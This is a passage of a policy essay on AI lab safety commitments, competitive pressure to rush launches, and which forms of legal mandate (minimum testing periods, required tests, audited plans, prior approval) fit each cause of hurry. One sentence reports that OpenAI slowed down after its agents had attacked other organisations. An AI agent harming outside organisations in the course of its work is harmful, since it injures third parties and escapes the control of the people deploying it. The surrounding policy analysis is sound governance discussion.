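Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Commenters on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether the earlier pledges had ever implied that Anthropic would pause even if its competitors didn't, and a pledge isn't much use for coordination when people disagree about what it required.

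There is evidence on the other side, though. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in 2023, and that it introduced its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at a reasonable cost without waiting for anyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company's new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and cites its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has since said that its own delay to the first stage of training is six weeks and is unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

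Labs sometimes slow down without a law requiring it. OpenAI did so after its agents had attacked other organisations, when carrying on as before would also have hurt the company. We don't know whether it will keep the new requirements if two years pass without another incident and Google is about to launch a new product.

The shared standards OpenAI now proposes would have the same problem with cheating unless someone could check compliance. OpenAI suggests setting thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss some gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. InfoCom also notes that the company did not say who would enforce the limits or what governments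 would do.

### Whether big labs would gain at small ones' expense

A large company can profit from a rule that costs every company the same amount. OpenAI could afford to hire human evaluators for GPT-4o, but a start-up might not be able to. Legislators should therefore be a little suspicious when the biggest labs ask for regulation, as they did in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI might gain from a mandate, but that doesn't make the mandate bad, just as its warnings about China aren't false merely because it might lose from one. Legislators can look at who would have to comply. California's revenue threshold, for example, leaves out nearly every start-up, and Anthropic's policy also recommends an effort "to spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance burden".

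However, a small lab that is exempt from the law and nearly matches the best models can launch while the others wait, just as a foreign competitor can. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover such a lab sooner than one based on revenue, but someone would have to test the lab's model to find out whether the law applied. A government testing centre could do that without charging the company.

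### Matching the mandate to the cause

The forms of mandate suit different causes of hurry.

| Cause of the hurry | Form that fits best | Why it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic rival's launch | Minimum testing period for all large labs | No lab can get ahead by testing for fewer days | Labs will argue about when the period starts |
| General competition that makes tests shallower | Required tests, with their content specified | A lab with more time may still skip an expensive test | The list of tests goes out of date |
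| A funding round | Minimum testing period | A lab that badly needs money would write itself a weak plan | It also delays launches that nobody hurried |
| The product calendar | Published plan that states the number of days, with a yearly audit | A lab can plan its launches around a number it chose | The lab may choose a low number |
| Leaders who overrule their testers | Prior approval | Someone outside the company judges the results | The regulator may be slow |
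| A Chinese company's launch | Minimum testing period that officials can shorten | American labs wait only while waiting is cheap | Labs will keep asking for exceptions |

A published testing plan with an audit is the mildest of these measures. It could work for a company that rushes launches out of habit, but it would do little about the pressure created by a rival's event, such as Google's conference. A lab that fears being the only one to wait will promise as few days of testing as it can, and the auditor will check only whether it kept that promise.

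Two employees said executives heard a warning about the models tested in 2026 and went ahead anyway. Prior approval is the only form that addresses this complaint, because more days of testing wouldn't have helped if the same people still made the decision. Prior approval is also the form most likely to cause long delays, so it makes sense only if overruled warnings are common or the models are very dangerous. Five disputed cases at one company don't establish that overruled warnings are common.

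Chinese competition needs a different remedy because Congress can't make a lab in Beijing wait. One possibility is to reduce *c* through common rules. OpenAI argued in September for international standards that would cover both open and closed models and help solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Setting such standards could take years, if it happens at all.

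Legislators could borrow from OpenAI's competitor clause. A law might set a 30-day testing period and let a federal testing centre shorten it if the centre confirmed that a foreign lab had released a comparable model. The centre would have to announce its decision and give its reasons. Unlike the clauses in the companies' own policies, this one would apply only to foreign competitors, and the centre would decide whether it applied, rather than the company.
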